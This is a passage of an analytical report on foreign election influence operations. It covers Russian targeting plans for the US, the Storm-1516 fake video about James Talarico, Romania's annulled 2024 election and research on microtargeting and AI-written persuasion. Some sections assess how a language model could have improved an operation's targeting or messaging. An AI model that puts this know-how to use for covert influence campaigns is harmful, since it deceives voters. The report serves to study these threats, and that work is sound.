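The choice of conservative states is harder to explain. Nobody expected Wyoming or Alabama to be close, so moving votes there could not help Trump win. For the goal on Ukraine, a person in Wyoming counts as much in a national poll as a person in Pennsylvania, but the agency was picking people who were likely to agree with it already. House Republicans held up money for Ukraine during the winter of 2023–24, and members from safe seats have most to fear from their own party's voters, so conservative states were good targets if the planners had this in mind. However, the planners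 described these voters as people with traditional values who usually vote Republican, which suggests that they were looking for a friendly audience.

The plan for fake Twitter accounts involved almost no targeting by state. Each state was to have two active accounts and two in reserve, so Wyoming would have had as many as Pennsylvania. The six swing states would have had 12% of the active accounts, although about 15% of Americans live there. This equal split shows that whoever planned the network was not thinking about which states would decide the election. It does not show who would have seen the posts, because an account that claims to be in Wyoming can have readers anywhere.

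The same company's plans for Ukraine were much more local. A manual for 2024 proposed a map of 50 online communities for each of 20 regions, with comments adapted to each one. The portions of the American plans that the Justice Department describes contain nothing so detailed about counties, towns or local disputes.

Mexico and Israel are the least obvious targets in the documents. The Mexican proposal resembles the ferry in the invented country because its political effect depends on something that happens abroad. Influencing American voters through another country adds steps, and each one can fail. If there were a one in five chance of changing Israeli opinion, a one in five chance that American Jews would then follow, and a one in five chance that this would change enough votes to matter, the whole plan would have a 1 in 125 chance of working. The agency asserted that Israeli opinion would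 affect Jewish voters in the United States, but its key indicator counted Israelis who supported Russia, so the plan could have met its target without changing any American votes.

Doppelganger did not always follow its plans. The FBI obtained records of its Facebook pages and advertisements, some of which appeared to contain AI-generated images and videos attacking American politicians. The affidavit names four pages: CNN California, Sacramento Inside, California News and California BBC. California was an odd choice for an operation that had listed six swing states, though the pages' advertisements may have run elsewhere. The fake news sites mostly followed the headlines. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) describes them concentrating on hot-button issues, and one fake story about migrants and Ukraine appeared while President Joe Biden was trying to pass a border bill tied to money for Ukraine.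 The story was reasonably well timed, but this required only reading the news.

### What the contractor told its paymasters

Later in September 2024, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that it had received hacked files from inside the Social Design Agency. CEPA's *We're Winning, Say Russia's Fake News Manufacturers* cites a count from the leaked documents of 33.9 million social media comments in the first third of 2024, or about 8.5 million a month. In an earlier proposal, the agency had set a target of 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany together. Bots and generous counting could each account for some of this growth, and the count does not show whether anyone read the comments.

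Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, saw the files and wrote about them in *Foreign Affairs* ("The Lies Russia Tells Itself"). Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024) discussed them on a Lawfare podcast. Rid argues that the contractors exaggerated their results to the officials who paid them, so the operation misled the Kremlin as well as its foreign audiences.

The documents in the affidavit support him. In one, the agency announced that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project", and as proof it collected 15 publications by foreign governments, technology companies and newspapers. Most of these were warnings about Doppelganger or reports that somebody had caught it. The agency was using warnings about the operation's size, written to help defenders, as evidence that the money was well spent.

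Gambashidze's meeting notes suggest that the agency chose subjects to please Kremlin officials. He recorded which ideas were "well received" by Kiriyenko and noted that officials were "expecting fake news from us every day". He also wrote that somebody had reported to "the President" about the project. The proposals were also sales documents, so even the six swing states may be there partly because a Kremlin official would recognise them.

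The exaggerated reports that Rid cites make it very unlikely that the people in charge knew which of their targets were working. They do not prove that the operation had no effect, because a contractor can exaggerate a real result as easily as invent one.

### Learning from inflated reports

A planner learns by comparing what happened at good targets with what happened at bad ones. Suppose that in the invented country one district in five responds to the bridge toll, and that a contractor tries one district and reports success. How much the planner should believe it depends on how often the contractor reports success after failing:

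odds after the report = odds before × (chance of a success report if the target worked ÷ chance of a success report if it did not)

Before the contractor reports, the planner estimates a 20% chance that the target worked. If the contractor is honest but has imperfect measurements, and reports success 80% of the time when the target worked and 20% of the time when it did not, a report of success is four times as likely if the target worked. It therefore raises the planner's estimate to 50%. If the contractor instead reports success 95% of the time when the target worked and 90% of the time when it did not, the same report raises the estimate to only 21%. Ten independent reports of this second kind would raise it to 30%, still below the 50% reached after one honest report.

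Even if the planner knows that the contractor exaggerates, discounting every report doesn't help when the reports from good and bad districts are nearly identical. A language model reading them would have the same difficulty, and might even do harm by finding a pattern in the small differences, such as which employee writes the most enthusiastic summaries.

The Social Design Agency also had some more reliable sources of information. Social networks deleted comments that linked to its websites, so it learned that posting such links in bulk was useless. Delivery problems like this can be spotted quickly because deleted comments are easy to see. The Good Old U.S.A. plan also included Facebook advertisements that would let staff follow reactions in real time and adjust later advertisements according to which group was most affected. This was a real feedback loop, but it measured emotional reactions,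 not votes or opinions about Ukraine.

The 51% goal was better, because an independent pollster could check it. But opinion on Ukraine also depends on the war, the economy and what American politicians say. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which would hide any effect the campaign could plausibly have had. If the figure had reached 51%, the agency would have taken the credit, but without an experiment like Working America's, nobody could have worked out whether the cause was targeting gamers, targeting swing states or events in Ukraine.

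### The fake video about James Talarico

Texas, which the 2023 plan had listed among the conservative states, had a closely watched Senate race in 2026. On 20 October, the day after early voting began there, an account on X posted a video, probably made with AI, in which a supposed former student falsely accused the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, of sexually abusing him. Shalev's *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (2026) reports that someone had created the account in September with a real man's name and photograph. The man told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that he was not the person in the video, and the San Antonio police had no report of such a case. Shalev writes a partisan newsletter, but MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes similar videos that misused real people's names and photographs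 to smear two Democratic Senate candidates.

The race was a sensible but obvious target. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, notes that it could have decided control of the Senate. The timing was slightly better chosen than the race. A story released at the start of early voting can reach people before they vote, while journalists are still checking it, though anyone could have found the date on the public election calendar.

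Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. In 2024 the group had spread a similar false accusation about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. Walz and Talarico had both worked as teachers, so the same story could be used against either of them. Storm-1516 may have started with the story and then looked for a prominent Democrat who fitted it.

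Researchers give different accounts of who directs Storm-1516. Darren Linvill of Clemson University called the group "IRA 2.0" in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), because he had found connections to another organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Graphika links the group to Russian military intelligence, according to *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (Shalev, 2026). *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* (gnidaproject) describes a more recent leak from the agency, which suggests that the group coordinates with the Presidential Administration. These accounts are compatible, since former employees of Prigozhin could be working for military intelligence and coordinating with the Presidential Administration. Shalev found no statement naming Russia from the FBI, the director of national intelligence or the federal cybersecurity agency as of the night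 before the election.

Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. Brandt reports more than 850,000 views in the first day, after which X suspended the account that had posted it. Two days after the video appeared, *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) cited a *New York Times* figure of close to a million views. By election day, Shalev put the total at more than 1.3 million.

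Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Brandt attributes this to a "data void", meaning that the claim was online before any reliable source had examined it. She thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

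Chatbots had performed much better in August, in the tests reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Reporters asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June, and every chatbot rejected the premise. Fact-checkers had by then had weeks to respond, so the two results are consistent with Brandt's explanation. The wrong answers probably reached fewer people than the video did, since few voters would ask about an accusation they had never heard of. But those who did ask were trying to find out whether it was true, which makes a wrong answer especially damaging.

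### Better targets for either operation

A model could have helped correct several problems in the Social Design Agency's plans. Using an equal number of accounts in every state ignores the electoral map, North Carolina was missing, and the agency's two goals, electing Trump and ending support for Ukraine, call for different audiences. The reasoning about Israel and Mexico was also questionable. But most of these corrections need only simple rules, and a competent American campaign worker would have made them in an afternoon. A model might have contributed more by searching American local papers for the kind of detail the agency had planned to use in Ukraine.

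Storm-1516 left less to improve because it had already picked an important race and a good moment. Its main limitation was reach. A generous assumption is that a quarter of the 1.3 million views came from different Texas voters. Eady and colleagues suggested an upper limit of 0.7 switched votes per 100 people for the 2016 posts. At that rate, about 2,300 people would have changed their vote, moving the margin by about 4,600. The 2018 Texas Senate race, which was unusually close for the state, was decided by about 215,000 votes. An accusation of abuse may do more damage than an ordinary political post, or it may win sympathy for the candidate once people learn that it is fake, but nobody has measured either effect. A smaller contest would need fewer votes, but X does not confine a video to one district, and most of the people who saw it would live elsewhere.

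The Social Design Agency measured its work by the number of comments it posted, so it had little reason to pay for better targeting. It had more reason to use a model to write more comments or a more impressive report. Its sponsors could have used a model to read a sample of the 33.9 million comments and check whether real Americans had replied to them. That might have taught the Kremlin more than any new list of states to target, but officials who had already told the president about the project had little reason to order such a check.

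## Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024

Romania elects its president in two rounds. Unless a candidate wins an absolute majority in the first, the top two go to a runoff, so a candidate can advance with a smaller share than the roughly half needed to win a two-candidate race like the Texas Senate election. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few Romanians had heard of before the campaign, came first with 22.9% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending.

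The Constitutional Court validated the first-round result on 2 December. Two days later the presidency published declassified intelligence documents that described a large coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu and suggested that a foreign state was involved. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court annulled the election. The electoral authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the new election, which was held in May 2025. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat George Simion of the far-right party AUR by 53.6% to 46.4%.

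### How few votes a runoff place took

| Candidate, November 2024 | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu (independent) | 2,120,401 | 22.9% |
| Elena Lasconi (Save Romania Union) | 1,772,500 | 19.2% |
| Marcel Ciolacu (Social Democrats) | 1,769,760 | 19.1% |
| George Simion (AUR) | 1,281,325 | 13.9% |
| Nicolae Ciucă (National Liberals, PNL) | 811,952 | 8.8% |
| All others | 1,486,248 | 16.1% |

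A candidate reaches the runoff by finishing in the top two. More than a third of the vote is always enough, because two rivals can't both get more than a third as well. The more evenly the rivals split the rest, the fewer votes a candidate needs. Georgescu needed about 1.77 million votes to beat Ciolacu. If the same 9.24 million people had chosen between two candidates, he would have needed 4.62 million to win, or 2.6 times as many.

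The rule was old, but the field was unusually fragmented in 2024. To reach the runoff, a newcomer would have had to overtake a second-placed candidate with about 30% of the vote in 2014 and 22.3% in 2019. In 2024, Lasconi beat Ciolacu for second place by 2,740 votes, so 1,371 people switching from her to him would have changed the runoff. The margin in Romania's closest presidential runoff, in 2009, was about 70,000 votes.

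The electoral rule makes it relatively easy to get an outsider into the runoff but does little to help the outsider win it. Polls taken after the first round in 2024 disagreed about who would have won the runoff, with one putting Lasconi two points ahead and another giving Georgescu 60%. In the rerun, Simion took 41% of the first-round vote but lost the runoff, where winning required 5.75 million votes.

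### Which audiences the campaign reached

The declassified documents are the main source on how the campaign worked. *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French state agency that tracks foreign digital interference, summarises them. About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active two weeks before the vote. They mostly posted comments, many under other candidates' videos, so that TikTok's recommendation system would treat Georgescu as a rising trend and show him to people who had come to watch something else.

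More than a hundred influencers with a combined following of about 8 million also took part, apparently without knowing whom they were helping. Most covered subjects such as fashion, beauty and entertainment. They described an ideal candidate without naming anyone, and the coordinated accounts then filled the comments with praise for Georgescu. The influencers were paid about €78 for every 20,000 followers. At that rate, reaching all 8 million would have cost roughly €31,000. The rate was based on audience size, regardless of whether the followers were young, rural, undecided or too young to vote.

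Broad targeting like this made more sense in Romania than in the United States. Romania elects its president by a single national count, so every vote is equally likely to decide the result and a planner has no reason to prefer one district to another. The planner only has to find people who are cheap to reach and open to persuasion. TikTok had almost 9 million users in a country of 19 million.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) lists the campaign's targets as voters aged 18 to 35, older voters in villages and small towns, and Romanians abroad. Together, these groups make up a large part of the electorate. EDMO inferred these targets from the published material, which can show who might have liked a video but not whom anyone chose to reach.

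In the month before the vote, Bogdan Peșchir, a programmer with cryptocurrency interests, gave at least $381,000 in TikTok gifts to influencers who supported Georgescu. Prosecutors have charged him with bribing 265 people with about $879,000 in such gifts, plus some bank transfers. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) quotes messages in which a man offered Peșchir at least 3,000 votes from Romanians in Germany. They are the most specific audience in the case, and the man selling the votes seems to have chosen them.

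Some of the advertising came too late to affect the first round. Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024) found in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate* that websites linked to AUR spent €46,000 promoting Georgescu on Facebook between 26 November and 2 December.

Romanian officials have also alleged real profiling. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that four companies with clear links to Russia had microtargeted Romanians. He described four kinds of story in use since 2022: nostalgia and identity, conspiracy theories, religion, and alternative medicine (Romania Insider, *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). Just before the rerun, the telecoms regulator, ANCOM, had similarly reported that a network of cloned news sites was profiling people to fit messages to "emotional niches"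 (Luca, *ANCOM confirmă, Federația Rusă se implică în alegerile din România*, 2025).

If these claims are right, someone was selecting audiences by temperament and belief, which is much more sophisticated than paying by follower count. But the published accounts do not include the profiles, the size of each group or any measure of who saw which content. ANCOM thought the network it described was trying to inflame grievances rather than promote a particular candidate, so the profiling may have had little to do with Georgescu's votes.

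### Four explanations for the surge

Investigators have good evidence that coordinated accounts promoted Georgescu and that influencers received undeclared money. They have much less evidence about who organised this activity or how many votes it changed.

Romania's tax authority and the news site Snoop found that a public relations agency, Kensington Communication, had commissioned the influencer campaign for the National Liberals, who had their own candidate. The agreed hashtag meant "balance and seriousness", but on FameUp, the platform that recruited the influencers, it became "balance and verticality". Other hashtags changed too. Kensington denies any part in the changes and has filed a criminal complaint. FameUp denies working with Georgescu or his supporters. Romanian intelligence had compared the use of small influencers to a Russian campaign in Ukraine, but at least some of the money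 came from a Romanian party.

The evidence of Russian direction is mostly circumstantial. The people who set up one network of 20,000 TikTok accounts used a Russian email service that is open to anyone, and controlled the network from computers that appeared to be in Turkey. According to the Institute for the Study of War, TikTok found that another network belonged to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and Snoop found that an advertising company with reported Kremlin ties sent at least €2 million to far-right Romanian media and influencers between 2016 and 2024. Florența said he had evidence connecting Georgescu to the 20,000 accounts but could not disclose it, according to Spotmedia's *Attorney General*. All this supports the view that Russia spent years cultivating an audience for candidates like Georgescu. It is weaker evidence that Russia ran his campaign, and Šlerka found in May 2025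 that Romania had published no direct proof that Russia did so.

The timing also casts doubt on part of the official explanation. Florența said that the 20,000 accounts became active a day before the vote. Georgescu had already risen in the polls from under 1% four weeks before the election to 10.6% on 20–21 November, so those accounts can't have caused that rise.

Domestic discontent explains much of the result. In a 2024 survey by the pollster IRES, up to 90% of Romanians aged 18 to 35 thought politicians were dishonest, and 67% were considering leaving the country. Georgescu and Simion together won 36.8% in November 2024. Six months later, with Georgescu off the ballot, Simion won 41%. Anger at the annulment may have added to his total, but most of this support clearly did not depend on one TikTok campaign. Discontent can't explain why so many voters chose Georgescu, an obscure independent,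 over Simion, who led an established party.

TikTok's recommendation system explains that better. It classed political videos from accounts linked to Georgescu as entertainment and kept showing them on election day. In a survey of users aged 18 to 35, 73% remembered seeing content about him often or very often, whether or not they followed him. VIGINUM cautions that heavy exposure alone does not explain a vote.

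The size of Georgescu's surge is another reason for caution. Starting from 10.6%, he needed about 790,000 more votes to reach the runoff. If a campaign gained 0.7 votes for every 100 people it reached, a generous upper limit for the Russian posts of 2016, it would have had to reach 113 million people, six times Romania's population. People may be easier to persuade about a candidate they have only just discovered. Even so, either the videos worked far better than ordinary political advertising, or most of the votes came from elsewhere. The polls may also have missed supporters he already had.

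| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Domestic discontent | Whether equally discontented places with little TikTok use voted for Georgescu at the same rate |
| TikTok's recommendations | TikTok's records of whether fake comments or ordinary viewing set off the spread of each video |
| A diverted party campaign | FameUp's records of who changed the hashtags, when, and who paid |
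| Russian direction | Instructions or payments from Russia, dated before the vote |

These explanations are compatible. A Russian-funded audience, a diverted Romanian campaign and an algorithm that readily spread his content could all have helped a candidate whom many people already wanted.

Court proceedings in 2026 have not settled the matter. Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*, reports that on 6 August the High Court allowed the trial of Georgescu and 21 others, including the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra, to begin. But the case concerns an alleged attempted coup, so even a conviction might reveal little about how anyone chose an audience on TikTok.

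In November 2026 the presidency admitted that the court's evidence had been incomplete, but said that later checks had confirmed it. It argued that the distortion must have affected the result because Georgescu rose from 3% to 23% in two weeks (Rachieru, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, 2026). That doesn't follow, since all four explanations predict a rise. The AUR deputy Laura Gherasim replied that the court had no proof of fraud capable of changing which candidates reached the runoff (Mediafax, *Laura Gherasim, deputat AUR, răspuns la punctul de vedere al Administrației Prezidențiale*, 2026). The court had ruled on unequal competition and broken campaign rules, and had not tried to measure the effect on votes.

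### Did anyone plan around the rule?

No public document shows that a planner calculated how few votes a candidate would need to reach the runoff. Luca cites a report by the French outlet Mediapart that Russia had planned to interfere since 2023. According to Mediapart, Russia wanted a president who might stop Romanian aid to Ukraine, and it first backed the politician Diana Șoșoacă, then turned to Georgescu when the Constitutional Court rejected her candidacy. If the report is right, the planners chose candidates for their political views, and the fragmented field may have been luck.

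A network of more than 27,000 fake accounts that TikTok removed is evidence against a plan built on the runoff rule. The accounts had mainly promoted AUR and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu. AUR's candidate, Simion, was competing with Georgescu for many of the same voters. If the two men had split their combined vote equally, each would have had 18.4% and missed the runoff. A planner who understood this would have concentrated on one of them. However, the network ran through a seller of fake engagement, which may have had several customers.

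It was easy to see that a candidate could reach the runoff with a small share of the vote. Jean-Marie Le Pen had done so in France in 2002 with less than 17%, and polls before the Romanian vote suggested that second place would take less than a fifth. Choosing the candidate was harder. An AtlasIntel poll of 20–22 November put Lasconi second with 17.8%, ahead of Simion with 16.9% and Georgescu with 8.1%. A sensible planner looking for a far-right candidate would have picked Simion, who needed only another point or so but finished fourth.

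The information available at the time favoured backing Simion, although in hindsight backing Georgescu looks far better. How the two plans should be judged also depends on the operation's aim. Georgescu never became president, and a pro-European did. But if the aim was to make Romanians distrust their elections, the operation achieved more than its planners could reasonably have expected, because they could not have counted on a court annulling the vote.

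A single success is weak evidence of skill, even when the goal is clear. Suppose that outsiders reach the runoff in 5% of fragmented elections without help, and that a good planner doubles this to 10%. Someone who starts 10% confident that a planner is good should be only 18% confident after one success, and 9.5% confident after one failure. Reliably telling a good planner from a useless one would take more than 400 elections with each. If forty useless planners each backed a different outsider, about two would succeed anyway, and investigators would study those two.

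The same problem affects any test of a language model on past elections. A current model asked where an influence operation could have had the most effect in Romania in 2024 could name Georgescu because it has read about him. A fair test must use an election held after the model was trained, and record the model's choice and reasons before the vote. Evaluators could then check each reason separately, such as how many votes a candidate would need to finish second and which voters were still undecided, instead of relying on who won.

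## Cambridge Analytica and experiments on tailoring messages to voters

The Romanian allegation that companies profiled voters by temperament and belief resembles the more famous case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that built profiles of American voters. In 2018 it became notorious for using Facebook data that most of those voters had never knowingly shared with it. It mostly worked for open campaigns, but its reputation still shapes what people expect from microtargeting, which means using data about small groups or individuals to choose or adapt messages for them.

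The company's marketing material claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), the UK's data protection regulator, seized 700 terabytes of the company's data and told Parliament that this was probably an exaggeration. It found evidence of these holdings as of September 2015, among others:

| Data | Items per person | People covered |
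|---|---|---|
| Voter files | About 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | About 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality scores | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five collections, which together would have held about 4,100 items on each of them. The list is incomplete, but most of the data on it was commercial data that other campaigns could also buy.

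The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used his personality quiz, which also collected data about their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan's company estimated people's personality traits from the pages they had liked and sold the results to Cambridge Analytica. These results eventually covered about 30 million American voters. Cambridge Analytica matched the voters to its own records by name, date of birth and location. It then scored them on partisanship and other traits and looked for groups of similar people a campaign could advertise to.

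According to the ICO, the company's analysts mostly used free, widely used software to test standard kinds of model and keep the most accurate. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public. The regulator could not work out whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. It also concluded that the company had not worked on the Brexit referendum, apart from some early enquiries.

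The UK Information Commissioner's Office was investigating data protection, so it did not measure whether anyone changed their vote. Its findings still make the strongest claims about Cambridge Analytica's influence unlikely, because personality targeting works only if the planner correctly infers a voter's personality from the pages they liked and knows which message works on that kind of person. Researchers have since tested the second condition directly.

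### Tailoring a message and choosing an audience

Microtargeting can mean two things, and the experiments mostly concern one of them. Suppose an operator can reach 30,000 people in the invented district of Tarn, half of them commuters and half pensioners. The operator has one message about the bridge toll and another about a clinic that may close.

| Message | Votes moved per 100 commuters | Votes moved per 100 pensioners | Average |
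|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge toll | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Clinic | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Sending everyone the toll message moves 150 votes. Tailoring, by sending commuters the toll message and pensioners the clinic message, moves 120 votes among commuters and 60 among pensioners, for a total of 180. The operator could instead use target selection and send the toll message only to commuters, which moves 120 votes for half the money and leaves the other half for another district.

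The gain from tailoring is

average effect when each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

which in Tarn is 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1 votes per 100 people. An experiment on tailoring measures this difference while keeping the audience fixed, so it does not measure targeting uplift. It is still relevant, because tailoring and target selection both depend on groups responding differently. If commuters and pensioners reacted identically to each message, neither would gain anything.

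### What the experiments found

The best result for tailoring comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023). According to MIT News, the researchers first randomly assigned more than 23,000 people to see either one of many video advertisements or none. The advertisements were about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers used the reactions to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. They then divided another 5,000 people into a control group and three groups that saw either an advertisement picked at random, the best single advertisement, or the one the model chose for each person.

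Choosing which advertisement to show each person by a single characteristic, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. The benefit also varied a lot between the two policies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that even randomly chosen messages moved opinion on basic income, while opinion on immigration clearly moved only with targeting. The benefits were even smaller in a second experiment, on a less common kind of campaign.

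A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a stock of advertisements. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans. Participants gave ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a 200-word argument that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of their characteristics. Others read an untailored argument or one tailored to the wrong characteristics, and a control group read nothing.

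Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points compared with the control group, and the generic message moved it by 6.2. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. On sanctions against China, the generic message was clearly better, at 11.9 points against 7.3. Messages tailored to the wrong person moved opinion by 3.1 points on average, about half as much as the generic one. Each extra personal characteristic used for tailoring added 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

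Hackenburg and Margetts thought GPT-4 might be relying on stereotypes, since a model that has learned the most common view among Democrats may be wrong about many individual Democrats. They also suggested that tailoring might work better in a conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested conversations between 19 models and 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's opinion and the reasons the person had given for it. In the second, they trained the model on conversations that included these details along with age, party and other facts. In the third, a second model used all of this information to pick the most promising of several draft replies. Compared with similar conversations without personal data,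 personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average and never by more than one point.

Other changes mattered much more than personalisation. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The gain from personalisation may be small partly because people who argue with a chatbot tell it what they object to, so the version without personal data could adapt too.

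| Experiment | What tailoring was compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, advertisements | The best single advertisement | 70% more effective, but less in a second experiment |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, GPT-4 messages | GPT-4's generic message | 1.4 points worse, possibly by chance |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversations | Conversations without personal data | 0.4 points better |

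Smaller experiments mostly match the last two rows. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that several kinds of AI message moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but found no evidence that customised messages beat a single generic one. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, assembled messages from separate components to suit each person in a British survey. One broad message did better, raising support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%. The tailored messages outperformed it only among people who already favoured climate action.

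The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is about charity rather than politics. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals across levels of personalisation. That comparison doesn't measure how much personal data adds. In a summary of research up to November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence on personalisation as mixed, with large studies finding little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

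### Why the results differ

Tappin and colleagues had tested their advertisements on thousands of people and knew which ones worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from a description of the reader. This probably explains much of the difference, and it would put a planner with plenty of personal data but no experiments at a disadvantage. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company advertising on Facebook finds out whether people bought its product, while a political campaign rarely gets such clear feedback.

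Guessing voters' traits is also risky because wrong guesses make tailored messages less persuasive. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored with correct data shifted readers' views by 4.8 points, compared with 3.1 points when the data were incorrect. If an operator's records were wrong about a third of voters, the average shift would be about 4.3 points, well below the 6.2 points that GPT-4's messages achieved without any data about the reader. Cambridge Analytica's predictions for people outside its original sample may have been wrong more than a third of the time.

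Results also depend on how researchers measure persuasion. The 2024 review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* notes that people rate tailored messages as more persuasive. But none of the three studies it covers that measured attitudes found a significant difference between tailored and untailored messages. A reader can recognise that an argument suits people like them without being persuaded by it.

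Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, relied on such ratings. They estimated that matching an advertisement to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000 compared with a typical mismatch, and an extra 11,405 compared with the worst possible match. The matched advertisements were equally good in both calculations, so the second figure is more than four times as large only because the alternative is worse. The smaller figure is more useful because no campaign would choose to send everyone the message that suits them least. Even the smaller figure counts people as persuaded when their rating crosses the middle of a five-point scale, which does not show that they would vote differently.

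A similar problem affects the experiment in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents had personal information about them. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had that information. But this result combines the effect of the information with the effect of debating a model. Separating them requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information.

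Tailoring may be more useful for putting people off a policy than for winning them over. Sorace and colleagues found that support for climate protection fell more among people who saw messages they were predicted to dislike than it rose among people who saw messages they were predicted to like. An operation meant to divide people could show each person the version of a policy they are predicted to dislike most. This is only one experiment on one subject, but it is more relevant to the aims of many influence operations than the usual research on how to win support.

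### The argument that most groups respond alike

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) made the best-known case against expecting much from targeting. They analysed 59 randomised experiments on political advertising and concluded, as their title puts it, that the effects are small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". If adverts move voters of all ages and political leanings by about the same small amount, a planner gains little by choosing whom to persuade. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, contrasts such findings with the popular claim that microtargeting can swing elections.

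This objection is serious, and it fits the tailoring results, since tailoring can hardly improve a good generic message if everyone reacts to it in the same way. But ordinary experiments are much better at measuring an average than at finding differences between groups. If an experiment is just large enough to detect an average effect, detecting a difference of the same size between two halves of the sample takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many. Some groups could therefore respond twice as strongly as others without most studies detecting it. However, if the average effect is half a vote per 100 people, a group that responds at twice the average yields only one vote per 100.

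Even if a message had the same effect everywhere, a planner would still have important choices to make, because places would differ in how likely a vote is to change the result and how much it costs to reach voters. Suppose the message moves 0.5 votes per 100 people in Ashwick, Brannock and Tarn. A crown spent in Tarn would still do thirty times as much to change the result as one spent in Ashwick, where one party has an enormous majority. The planner would then choose between places on those two factors alone. This would be easier, since election results and advertising prices are often public, and a planner who needs only those has less use for a language model.

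The same message can raise turnout among some people and lower it among others. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media advertising against Donald Trump in five battleground states in 2020. The advertising had no detectable effect on average turnout, but turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. An operation trying to keep some people at home would have missed these opposite effects if it had looked only at the average. Both changes helped Biden, so his side had no reason to exclude either group.

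The 2016 advertisements that discouraged voting might be a stronger example, since people who saw them turned out less. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, reports that Young Mie Kim's team compared these viewers with people of similar age, income, education and ideology. However, the advertisers may have known something about their targets that the researchers' survey did not capture. Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, make a theoretical case for sometimes targeting groups that favour the opponent, using a model in which voters learn about their own preferences from messages.

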